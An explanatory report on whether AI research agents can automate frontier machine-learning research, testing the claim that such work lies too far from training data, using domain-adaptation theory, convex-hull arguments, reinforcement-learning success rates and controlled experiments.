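# Novelty beyond the training data as a limit on AI research agents, and whether data can cover frontier machine-learning work

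## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its best-known products are language models, which learn from very large collections of text to write prose and computer code. Human researchers have improved these models by thinking of new training methods, writing the code for them, running it on specialised chips and judging whether the methods helped. AI developers now give parts of this work to AI research agents, which are language models with tools that let them edit files, run programs and read the results. If agents could do all of this work, each generation of AI could speed up work on the next.

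As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there.

Sceptics doubt that agents will get as far with the machine-learning research that matters most. In their view it lies too far from anything in the models' training data, and the data that would help hardly exists. The argument contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

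1. Models do worse the further a task lies from the data they learned from.
2. Frontier machine-learning work, meaning work on the methods behind the largest and most advanced models, lies far from that data.
3. The most valuable methods show their benefit only in very large training runs, so few examples of anyone finding such a method exist, and companies keep many of those private.
4. Greater capability will not make up for this: stronger models of the same general kind will still fall short of human researchers on frontier work.

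An early version of claim 3 appeared in August 2022 on the forum LessWrong. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had published a long forecast of AI progress two years before, explained why she now expected powerful AI sooner. One reason was that she no longer thought AI would have to automate science in general before it transformed the world. Automating most of machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, she now thought, because faster AI research would soon make it possible to automate the rest of science. If the field needed ten years to build an AI scientist, and automated AI developers made the field ten times faster, it would take one year instead.

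A pseudonymous writer on language models, nostalgebraist, objected in a comment that AI research was often short of computing power, which extra labour would not fix. The models Minerva and Chinchilla had recently set records on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Minerva applied existing techniques to a very large model, and Chinchilla used better settings than an earlier model with the same design and training compute. In a parenthetical aside, nostalgebraist named hardware and specialised algorithms for large-scale training as areas where a shortage of human labour did slow progress. Nostalgebraist added that this work was much more specialised than AI research in general, "so there's less available pretraining data on it", especially since more of it was likely to be private intellectual property.

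That is a guess made without measurements, and it covers only the scarcity and secrecy in claim 3. Nostalgebraist did not say there that the best methods help only at scale, or that stronger models would stay stuck. The two examples also fit claim 2 poorly, since both records came mostly from already published techniques.

### How a language model gets its abilities

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training lowers the average loss over N tokens,

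L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. After each batch of text an optimizer, the rule that turns errors into corrections, adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

The training distribution is the range of examples the model learned from, together with their frequencies. Frequency matters because the loss is an average over those examples. A technique explained in thousands of tutorials contributes many terms to that average, one mentioned in three blog posts contributes almost none, and one that nobody outside a company has written about contributes none. This is the simplest reason to expect claim 1 to hold.

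Post-training covers the later stages, which shape the model for use. One kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), bears directly on research agents. The model attempts a task such as repairing a faulty program, an automatic check tests the result, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. As the research organisation Forethought points out in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the model must already succeed at some minimum rate, or there is nothing to reinforce. This limit affected *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of tests that take agents through a whole cycle of AI research in working code. Only frontier models scored above a trivial level on its tasks, so the researchers could not use the tasks to train smaller ones.

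Past that threshold, a model's own successful attempts become training data that no human had to write. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) pursues the same goal with a program that generates and checks complete machine-learning research tasks for agents to practise on. Training data can therefore come to cover work that is missing from the published record.

A task is out-of-distribution (OOD) when the training distribution contains it rarely or never. This is a matter of degree, and it depends on how one measures distance from the training distribution and how finely one divides the task. Learning theory has several formal proposals for measuring that distance. The effect of dividing a task is clear in large-scale training. For example, very few public documents record a complete attempt to train a model at the largest scale, but such an attempt consists largely of reading logs, editing configuration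 files and comparing curves, all of which are common in public text. Coverage is the extent to which the training data contains the skills and facts that a task needs. It can be good for each part of a task but poor for the whole.

### The steps of a research project

A machine-learning project usually runs through six steps: choosing a question, proposing a method, coding it, running it, interpreting the results and scaling up. Take the learning rate, the number that sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each update. If it is too high, training becomes unstable; if it is too low, training crawls. A researcher might ask how the rate should fall over the course of a run, and propose a cosine schedule:

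η(t) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T)),

where t is the current update and T the last one. The rate starts at η_max, falls slowly, then faster, then slowly again until it reaches η_min. Coding this takes a few lines. Running it means training the same model under the old schedule and the new one, several times each, with different random starting points.

Interpretation is harder, because the researcher has to decide whether the difference in loss is larger than the variation between repeated runs, and whether the old schedule was tuned as much as the new one. The next step is scaling up, which means repeating the comparison in larger runs, because a gain in a small model can vanish in a large one. Researchers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, called FLOP. A frontier training run is one whose total is near the largest that any developer has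 used at the time.

Large training runs have their own requirements. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) lists a stable optimizer (several well-known ones are unstable), careful schedules for the learning rate and batch size, and systems that spread the work across many chips and catch numerical faults during training. Its author thinks the systems are now often the hardest part, because researchers have done most of the work on the rest. If that is right, much frontier work is engineering, though of a kind that few people outside large companies practise.

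An agent works in a loop. A program around the model, called the harness, gives it the task and the state of its files. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. This can continue for days. When the record of commands and outputs grows too long for the model to take in, the harness condenses it.

Current agents handle the middle of this sequence better than its ends. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents debugged code, managed their chips and ran heavy experiments without human help. Experts found the agents' opening hypotheses cogent and interesting, but after experiments refuted them, the agents struggled to find a new approach. They also lost track of instructions when the harness condensed the record. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes an agent that finds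 in the first hour that a particular activation function (a small component of the network) helps, then often spends the rest of the run adjusting learning rates and random seeds around it. Agents in these experiments also often left their chips idle.

Some of this may support claim 1, if coding is the familiar part of the work and judgement the unfamiliar part. But leaving chips idle and forgetting instructions have little to do with novelty, and an agent can fail at an original project for reasons that would also make it fail at a routine one. Studies from 2024 and 2025 that *ML-AutoResearch* cites found that models proposed novel ideas but could not reliably carry them out.

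### Three senses of "new"

The cosine schedule appears again in *Automating ML for Science*, where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, treated it as a creative breakthrough in run after run, although it has been standard practice for years. The mistake is useful because "novel" has at least three meanings, and the cosine schedule illustrates all of them.

A method is new to the world when nobody knew it before. The cosine schedule was new to the world in 2016, when Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter introduced it. A method is new to the model when it is absent from that model's training data, whether or not people know it. The cosine schedule would still be new to a language model whose training text stopped in 2015. If that model arrived at the idea by itself, the result would be impressive but would add nothing to human knowledge. Claude Code's proposal was neither new to the world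 nor new to the model.

Recombination means making a new result by combining or adapting known techniques. Loshchilov and Hutter's cosine schedule is also an example. Researchers had long lowered the learning rate during training, the cosine is a very old curve, and the schedule's periodic restarts were common in other branches of optimisation. So a result can be new and still be only a small step from existing knowledge.

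Much of the dispute over research agents is about that last possibility, which is hard to settle by counting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites a 2025 benchmark study that did not find the models of that time producing novel hypotheses, algorithms or architectures. The study left open whether anyone could define scientific novelty formally enough for an agent to aim at it.

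### How the claims come apart

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) combines claims 1 and 2 most plainly. It argues that research by definition addresses questions that existing knowledge covers poorly, while agents by construction learn from what already exists, so they are least reliable on the original core of a paper. It says that an agent asked to design an experiment will offer something recognisable from the literature, and that an agent asked to explain a strange result will give the common explanation. These observations are plausible, but the inference from definitions is weaker because it assumes that whatever is new to the world is far from the training data. The cosine schedule, for example, was new to the world but not far from the training data.

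Claim 1 can therefore be true without the others. Models might falter on remote tasks even though most valuable machine-learning research consists of short steps from published work, small public experiments are enough to reveal the benefit, and each generation of models can reach a little further. Cotra expected something close to this in 2022, predicting that coding models "operating pretty close to their training distributions" would massively speed up AI research before any model could learn wholly new skills efficiently. Another commenter on her post doubted that this would go far. The commenter granted that a machine can search through small changes to architectures, loss functions and optimizers, but said that a fundamentally better learning algorithm may not be among them.

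Claim 2 could be true without the other claims if the best ideas were strange but anyone could test them on a single chip and publish them. Frontier work would then lie far from the training data for reasons unrelated to scale or secrecy. Models might still do well at it despite that distance if they had learned habits of inquiry that carry over to unfamiliar subjects, such as changing one thing at a time.

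For claim 3, Forethought supplies the best current statement and a reason to doubt the conclusion sceptics draw from it. A method is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain (how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one) changes, usually upwards, with the compute used. Forethought's main example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose lead over the design it replaced widened as training runs grew. But a widening lead also makes a method easier to spot. Forethought argues that if nobody had yet discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would stand out in 2026, because it would still beat the old design a hundredfold, compared with a thousandfold for a good one. Large experiments would then require less research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the time and compute.

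On this account, the record of such discoveries could be sparse and mostly private even though researchers make them by familiar steps, training models at several sizes, plotting the results and extending the curve. Somebody still has to test the method at the size where it works best, and few people have the chips to do so. This shortage of compute limits human researchers too. Secrecy limits some developers more than others, since a company can train its models on its own records even if nobody else can.

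Claim 4 has the most prominent defenders, often for reasons that have little to do with the other three claims. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes the disagreement as it stood in 2024. François Chollet, who devised the ARC reasoning tests, held that language models were fundamentally incapable of general reasoning and only seemed to reason because they had seen so many problems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that further scaling could plausibly produce a system able to stand in for an AI researcher by 2027. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), the news outlet Transformer quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) counters that language models still improve with scale, and that if they ever stop, the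 leading companies will try the alternatives they already have until one works.

A lasting gap between models and humans could have causes other than distance from the training data. A model that could not retain what it learned from one month to the next would fall behind human colleagues on ordinary work, even if its training data covered that work well. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a similar argument for more than a year, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still maintains that missing learning abilities hold models back in everyday jobs.

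Patel has nonetheless given up claim 4 for AI research. In August 2026 a critic's account, *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Ryan Greenblatt*, described him as believing that AI learns a skill only from examples of that skill, with modest novelty from combining them. By November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The change in between was mainly AI's progress in fields where a machine can check the answer. Whether that progress carries over to machine-learning research depends on how much of the research a machine can check, and a scale-dependent method takes a lot of compute to check even after someone has thought of it.

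## Learning theory on tasks far from the training data

Claim 1 is that models do worse the further a task lies from their training data. The best-known theorem on the subject does not prove this, though it may appear to at first. It comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which analyzes how well a classifier trained on one kind of data will do on another. In one of the paper's examples, a spam filter trained on the email of current users (the source domain) must serve a new user whose email is different (the target domain).

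### A limit on error in a new domain

Write ε_S(h) for the share of source emails that a filter h gets wrong, and ε_T(h) for the share of target emails. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the theorem is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The divergence d measures the distance between the domains. Any two filters that the learning method could have produced will disagree at some rate on source emails and at some rate on target emails. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of filters, so it lies between 0 and 2. The best joint filter is the one with the smallest sum of error rates on the two domains, and the last term, λ, is that sum.

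Suppose the filter gets 2% of source emails wrong. Some pair of possible filters disagrees on 5% of source emails and 35% of target emails, and no pair shows a larger difference, so d is 0.6. The best joint filter gets 2% wrong on the source and 3% on the target, so λ is 0.05. The limit on the new user's error rate is then

0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37.

The proof shows that this bound can be loose, so it allows for failure without predicting it. On source emails, the learned filter and the best joint filter can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 4% of the time. By the definition of d, their disagreement can be at most 30 percentage points higher on target emails, or 34%. Adding the joint filter's own 3% error gives the bound of 37%. But the 30 points come from the worst pair of filters in the class. The learned filter may agree with the best joint filter on almost all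 target emails, in which case the new user sees an error rate near 3%.

A program can make no errors even when the divergence is as large as possible. Suppose a program learns to judge whether sums are correct from examples with short numbers, and is then tested only on long ones. If the class of possible programs includes two that agree on every short sum and disagree on every long one, d is 2, its maximum. The limit on the error rate is then at least 1, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. A program that has learned how to add will still make no mistakes on the long sums.

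Ben-David and colleagues also showed how to estimate d without knowing any right answers, by training a second classifier to tell source examples from target examples. A divergence of 0.6 means that the best such classifier is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anyone with access to a company's private training logs could train a classifier to tell them from public machine-learning code. It would probably do very well, if only because the file names and formatting differ, so d would be high whether or not the private work needed unfamiliar skills. Expanding the class of models can raise d but never lower it, because a larger class contains more pairs of models that might disagree. A more flexible model can therefore have a larger divergence term even if it does better in practice.

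The λ term gives the sceptics a stronger argument. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if no single classifier does well in both domains, training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good one for the target. For example, the rule "prefer whichever method wins in small training runs" may work well on small runs, but it fails on large ones if the ranking of methods often reverses there. A rule that also considers how each method's lead changes with size might succeed at both scales, which would make λ small. Whether such a rule exists depends on how training methods behave, so the question has to be answered empirically.

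The same theory also covers training on a mix of source and target data. If training gives a weight α to errors on target examples and 1 − α to errors on source examples, the weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the spam example, equal weights would cut this bound from 0.35 to 0.175, although a small target sample gives noisy estimates. For frontier machine learning, the benefit of target data favours companies that can train on their own records.

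All of this concerns binary classifiers. A research agent writes code and text over many steps, so the theorem applies to it only by analogy.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

Another way to define distance from the training data is geometric. Each training example is a point in a space with d dimensions, where d now stands for the number of values that describe an example. The convex hull of the examples is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A model interpolates when a new input lies inside the hull and extrapolates otherwise.

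People commonly assume that models do well when they interpolate and badly when they extrapolate. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that in high dimensions models hardly ever interpolate. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball, in which the number of training examples needed to keep a new point inside the hull grows roughly as

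N ≈ 2^(d/2) / d.

At 100 dimensions this comes to about 11 trillion examples, and a small colour photograph from a standard test set has 3,072 dimensions.

With real images, the hull stops being useful even sooner. Balestriero and colleagues took random subsets of the 512 numbers that a trained image network uses to describe a picture. With 10 numbers, 90% of new ImageNet pictures fell inside the hull of about a million training pictures. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Yet image networks classify new pictures well, in some tests better than people do. Being outside the hull therefore cannot be what makes a model fail, and the researchers concluded that it is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises.

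An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. A new example therefore tends to fall outside the convex hull of the training data even when it comes from the same distribution.

One reply is that the researchers tested for interpolation in the wrong space. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer into the few dimensions it actually used. Better models used fewer dimensions, and in the compressed space most test examples lay inside the training data's convex hull. But Bonnasse-Gahot also found that being inside the hull did not seem to be the relevant criterion. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that image classification requires a lot of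 extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional space, and describes its extent as "significant yet limited". That suggests measuring how far outside the hull an input lies. The two sides disagree about whether networks interpolate, but neither found that being inside the hull explains good performance.

### The Novelty Horizon

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) also use the convex hull in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, which tries to set a limit on what language models can do in science. They place a task beyond a model's horizon if it meets any of three conditions: it needs an output outside the convex hull of the training data, it needs causal reasoning that the model's learned correlations do not contain, or it needs information from after the training data ends. They argue that larger models, more data and better prompts cannot overcome this limit. This would be the strongest available form of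 claim 4, derived from theory.

The hull condition cannot support this argument, because it can predict failure for almost every new input or almost none, depending on the space used. Kimuya and colleagues leave the choice of space open, suggesting token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model) or other learned features. Such spaces usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so almost every new input would lie outside the hull, including inputs that models handle well. In a compressed space like Bonnasse-Gahot's, most inputs would lie inside.

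Their experiment used a short circuit protected by diodes, components that limit the voltage. They argued in words that this circuit lies outside the hull, because no mixture of textbook accounts of resistors, diodes and random noise could reproduce its behaviour. They then asked a GPT-5.2-class model to write a program to generate realistic measurements. One prompt gave only the supply voltages and currents, and the other described the circuit and the full procedure. With a 2.5-volt supply, the real short circuit averaged 0.91 volts and 8.5 amperes. The program from the basic prompt gave 2.5 volts and 50 amperes, and the program from the detailed prompt gave 0.05 volts and 4.9 amperes.

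Those bad errors do not fit the theory well. Kimuya and colleagues place readings below 0.3 volts inside the horizon because textbooks cover that range thoroughly, and they predict only gradual, correctable errors there. All the readings from the detailed prompt fell in that range, yet voltage went down as current went up, which is impossible for an ordinary resistor. They acknowledge this failure and attribute it to a superficial grasp of the physics. If so, the model failed on familiar material, and distance from the training data does not explain the failure.

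The result they call most striking is that resistance in the generated data equalled voltage divided by current to within about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, whereas the real measurements left a discrepancy of about 0.006 ohms. They took this as proof that the model had not generated voltage and current as independent measurements. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for a "computed" resistance. Their appendix describes a typical program as adding separate random noise to voltage and current and then dividing one by the other, which leaves no discrepancy even when the noise is independent. Power in the real data matches voltage times current just as exactly, presumably because it was also calculated.

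The task is also an odd test of research ability, since the model has to make up measurements. A research agent can run the experiment and read the results, which gives it information newer than its training data. Kimuya and colleagues partly accept this point, since they propose connecting a language model to a physics simulator as one way across the horizon. Agents that run code already work in a similar way.

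The causal condition is a more serious idea. A model could well fail because it has learned how people write about a mechanism without learning the mechanism, but this experiment does not isolate that cause. It also tested one circuit with one class of model, so it cannot show that scaling will not help. The paper's conclusion is milder than its theory. It reports "strong limitations" under the conditions tested and does not claim that language models can never generate novel data.

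### New results from known parts

The hull treats each task as a single point, but a research project has parts, and a model may know all of them without ever having seen them together. Suppose a model knows 1,000 machine-learning techniques. The number of ways to choose three is

(1,000 × 999 × 998) / 6 = 166,167,000.

Given 1,000 techniques, there are about 166 million possible sets of three. A million papers that each tried a different set would cover 0.6% of them. A result can therefore be new to the world even when the training data covers every technique it uses.

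Researchers call the ability to handle such cases compositional generalisation. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model translates commands into actions. In training it sees "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left". The test is "jump twice and turn left", which is new as a whole but combines known commands in a known way. A test with a command absent from training would be a different and harder problem.

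To produce a new combination, a model may also need to have learned how the parts fit together. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to produce a picture of a peacock eating rice, which it can do if it has learned how a bird eats rice from another example, such as a chicken. The paper's theorem requires that, for each component of the new combination, the inputs it depends on have appeared together somewhere in training. This is easier to satisfy when each component depends on fewer inputs.

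Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, prove a similar result for reasoning. They distinguish skills, such as substituting one expression into another, from routing, which means choosing which earlier result to use next and where. Under their assumptions, a model that has learned skills and routing as separate pieces can recombine them on new problems if each local connection appeared at least once in training. Their controlled experiments with artificial text puzzles support this.

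So some of the 166 million sets of three are harder for a model to handle than others. A model may be familiar with an optimizer, a learning-rate schedule and a low-precision number format separately. But if the format causes rounding errors that interfere with this particular optimizer, and no training example shows anything similar, the model lacks a connection that the combination needs. It might still find the problem by running the code. The theorems cover only what a model can do from training alone, so they leave out what an agent learns from its own experiments.

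The count also leaves out new primitives, meaning techniques that are not on the list and that no combination of listed ones produces. A single new technique can be combined with two old ones in 499,500 ways, so a field that stopped finding primitives would miss many possible combinations. But it is often hard to say what counts as a primitive. The cosine schedule, for example, looks like one in a list of training techniques, but it could also be called a recombination, given where its parts came from.

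The other omission is how to know which combination to try. At one hour per test, a single machine would need about 19,000 years to test all the sets of three, and most would presumably be useless. If one in a million were valuable, there would be about 166 worth finding. Recombination makes a vast number of new results possible for a model that knows only old techniques, but the model needs research taste to pick among them. If a set's value appears only in large runs, an hour on one machine would not reveal it.

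### Why reinforcement learning needs some successes

Reinforcement learning offers a way to acquire that kind of judgement without human examples, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. In the simplest version, each update to the model's parameters is proportional to

reward × ∇ log p(attempt),

where the second factor is the direction of change that makes the attempt more likely. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a failed attempt changes nothing.

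Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the probability p that a single attempt succeeds is one in a million, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1% in 1,000 attempts, 63% in a million, and 95% in three million. The model will therefore almost certainly learn nothing from around 1,000 attempts, but a few million will very probably give it a success to learn from.

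Common training methods add a further condition because they score each attempt against its group's average. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) explain in *F-GRPO* that the model therefore learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of N attempts contains both outcomes is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. For groups of eight and a one-in-a-million chance of success, only about eight groups in a million are useful.

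Pretraining sets the starting value of p. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler procedure than reinforcement learning, in which N answers are drawn from a model and the best is kept. They proved that this works only if the model gives good answers enough probability, roughly at least 1/N of the probability an ideal source would give them. (They call this property coverage, a narrower meaning than how well training data covers a task.) They see little hope of getting such a model from next-token prediction if the training data rarely contains good answers to the task. This is the best theoretical support for claim 1, because it links the rarity of good answers in the data to a required number of draws that can grow without limit.

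*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) calculates how many checks training needs for a simplified model in which only the last layer learns and each question has one right answer. The number grows in proportion to 1/p. If the model is no better than a random guesser, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Suppose a solution takes six decisions, each with ten options that look equally good, and only one sequence is right. The chance of guessing it is one in a million. If a check could confirm each decision as the model made it, the model would need at most ten checks per decision, or 60 in total.

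Training on easier problems can raise the one-in-a-million chance, as can a hint or an error message from a failed run. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable. Experiments on small models with fully known training data test this more directly than theory can.

What theory does show is how much depends on the price of an attempt. Where a program can check an answer, *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes, the check is instant and almost free. Some round figures, chosen only for illustration, show what follows:

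| Cost of one attempt and its check | Cost of a million attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 cent (a short problem with a checkable answer) | $10,000 |
| $10 (a small training experiment) | $10 million |
| $10 million (a large training run) | $10 trillion |

Mathematics, where AI has recently settled famous problems, often belongs in the top row because checking a formal proof takes little computing. Searching with the same one-in-a-million chance takes modest resources there but is impossible in the bottom row. Machine-learning research has work in every row. An agent can test a faster piece of code in seconds, but finding out whether a new training method still helps at the largest scale may take a run that lasts weeks.

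A developer that can afford only ten large runs needs each one to have a much better chance of success. Ten runs with a 10% chance each will succeed at least once about 65% of the time, compared with 0.001% if each has a one-in-a-million chance. Human researchers have the same constraint, and they handle it by testing most ideas in small experiments and saving large runs for the few that survive. An agent can do this too, and for less money if its labour costs less than a person's. For both, the approach works least well for methods whose benefit hardly shows in a small run.

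## Controlled experiments with known training data

Companies rarely publish the training data for their largest models, so outsiders cannot measure how far a research task lies from that data. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues approached the problem indirectly by altering familiar tasks so that the method stayed the same but the usual answers were wrong. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, where 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89. GPT-4, then the strongest model, did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but much worse than on the originals, so part of its skill depended on the familiar versions. Wu and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they had to assume that the altered versions were rare in it.

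Udandarao and colleagues could look, because the image models in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) had learned from public collections of captioned pictures. They counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in those collections and tested 34 models that recognise or generate images. Performance roughly followed

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(number of examples),

so each tenfold increase in examples brought about the same improvement. Rare concepts did badly, but they were also the cheapest to improve. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 takes 900 new ones, while the same gain from a starting point of 100,000 takes 900,000. This is a correlation, and it concerns single concepts, which are much simpler than a research project.

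Since then, developers have started using RLVR to train language models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Such a model can add in base 9 one digit at a time, and an agent can write a short program to do it. Scores on the ARC tests, which use deliberately unfamiliar puzzles, have also risen steeply. But the written reasoning might work only on problems like those in the training data.

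### Small models trained from scratch

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested that possibility on models trained only on data they had made themselves. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and learned two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. In the main test, the model had to apply two operations in a row and write out its steps as well as the answer.

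The models got everything right on pairings from the training data. They succeeded 0.01% of the time on new pairings of operations they had been trained on, and never when a pairing included an operation that wasn't in the training data. One model was trained on every pairing except the second operation applied twice. When tested on that pairing, it wrote the correct reasoning but almost always gave a wrong answer. Another model was trained on the two operations in one order only. When tested on the reverse order, it wrote the wrong steps but always reached the right answer, because these two operations give the same result in either order.

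Models also performed worse after small changes to the form of a problem. Those trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Inserting a stray symbol into the question also reduced performance.

These results support claim 1 in a setting where the distance from the training data is known, but the training data was extremely narrow. Training on three pairings of two operations does little to make a model learn each operation separately, because three memorised rules fit the data equally well. Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on error under such shifts, but like Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, it does not predict failure.

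Fine-tuning also fixed the failure quickly when about 15 in every 100,000 examples were of the new kind. Outsiders may not have even those few examples of a method that one company keeps secret.

Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends after fine-tuning two general language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same artificial problems, so the failures are less likely to come only from small model size. The results are weaker evidence about a frontier model that has been trained on thousands of kinds of task and can run code to check its answer.

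### Three kinds of new mathematics problem

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) separated kinds of novelty that the string experiments combine. They wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems at set levels of difficulty. They used reinforcement learning to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on problems that differed from the training problems in one chosen way.

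| Kind of generalisation | Practice problem | Test problem | Effect of training on test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count the rectangles in a 12-sided polygon | Gains in most fields, from 8 points in geometry to 53 in logic puzzles |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials | Little or no gain in most settings |
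| Transformative | Count words of a fixed length case by case | Count words of any length by counting too many and subtracting | Accuracy near zero in most settings |

Combining skills remained hard even after training raised the model's accuracy on one of them, a geometry skill, from 13% to roughly 80%. The best two settings for combining skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, and most of that gain disappeared when Sun and colleagues replaced the practised skills with related ones. In one transformative setting, the model solved 70% of unusual matrix problems before training. Practice on ordinary matrix problems cut this by 30 points, apparently by reinforcing a method that did not suit the unusual ones.

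The transformative failures matter most for research agents, because a new method sometimes requires dropping a familiar one. But the model was small and had only a short course of training. The experiment also controls only how far the test problems are from the practice problems, and nobody outside the model's developer knows how much of the test material its pretraining had covered.

Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. All of them did well on the easiest levels and fell towards zero on the hardest. This decline is separate from the question of novelty, because a longer problem can be of an entirely familiar kind. On matrix problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, calculation made up about 65% of its written reasoning at the easiest level but less than 40% at the hardest, and guesses made up much of the difference.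 An agent that uses a program for the calculation avoids that failure, and today's models are several generations newer.

### How much exposure a model needs

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled everything their models saw, from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems, for example about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it required, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

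In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The pretrained model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20, even in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on the 11-to-14 range improved results on both groups. Training on problems the model could already solve, or on problems far beyond its ability, helped much less. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence".

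The second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a particular setting. The pretraining problems in that setting were the simplest kind, with two operations each, while those in reinforcement learning had up to 20. When the setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to it. At 1%, it succeeded even on the hardest problems, so pretraining needed to include simple examples of the setting but did not need difficult ones.

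The experiment did not separate the amount of text about the new subject from its share of the training data, so it is unclear how the result applies to a frontier model. Pretraining used 10 billion tokens, so 1% was 100 million tokens, or about 1,000 long books. If the amount matters, many branches of machine learning could reach that level. If the share matters, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 100 billion about the new subject, far more than a specialised branch is likely to have.

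A smaller experiment supports the view that rarity in pretraining slows later learning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, pretrained a network on images of handwritten digits, making some digits much rarer than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. The more uneven the pretraining data, the more steps the network took to master the rare digits. It eventually mastered them, which suggests that rarity delayed learning rather than preventing it, at least for a task with only ten possible answers.

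### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

In these experiments, reinforcement learning sometimes gave models abilities they had not learned in pretraining. The best-known evidence that it does not is from 2025. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training that only makes a model more reliable should raise pass@1 but leave pass@k unchanged when k is large.

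The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the tasks covered mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt, and training raises the first chance to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But given 256 attempts, the original model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

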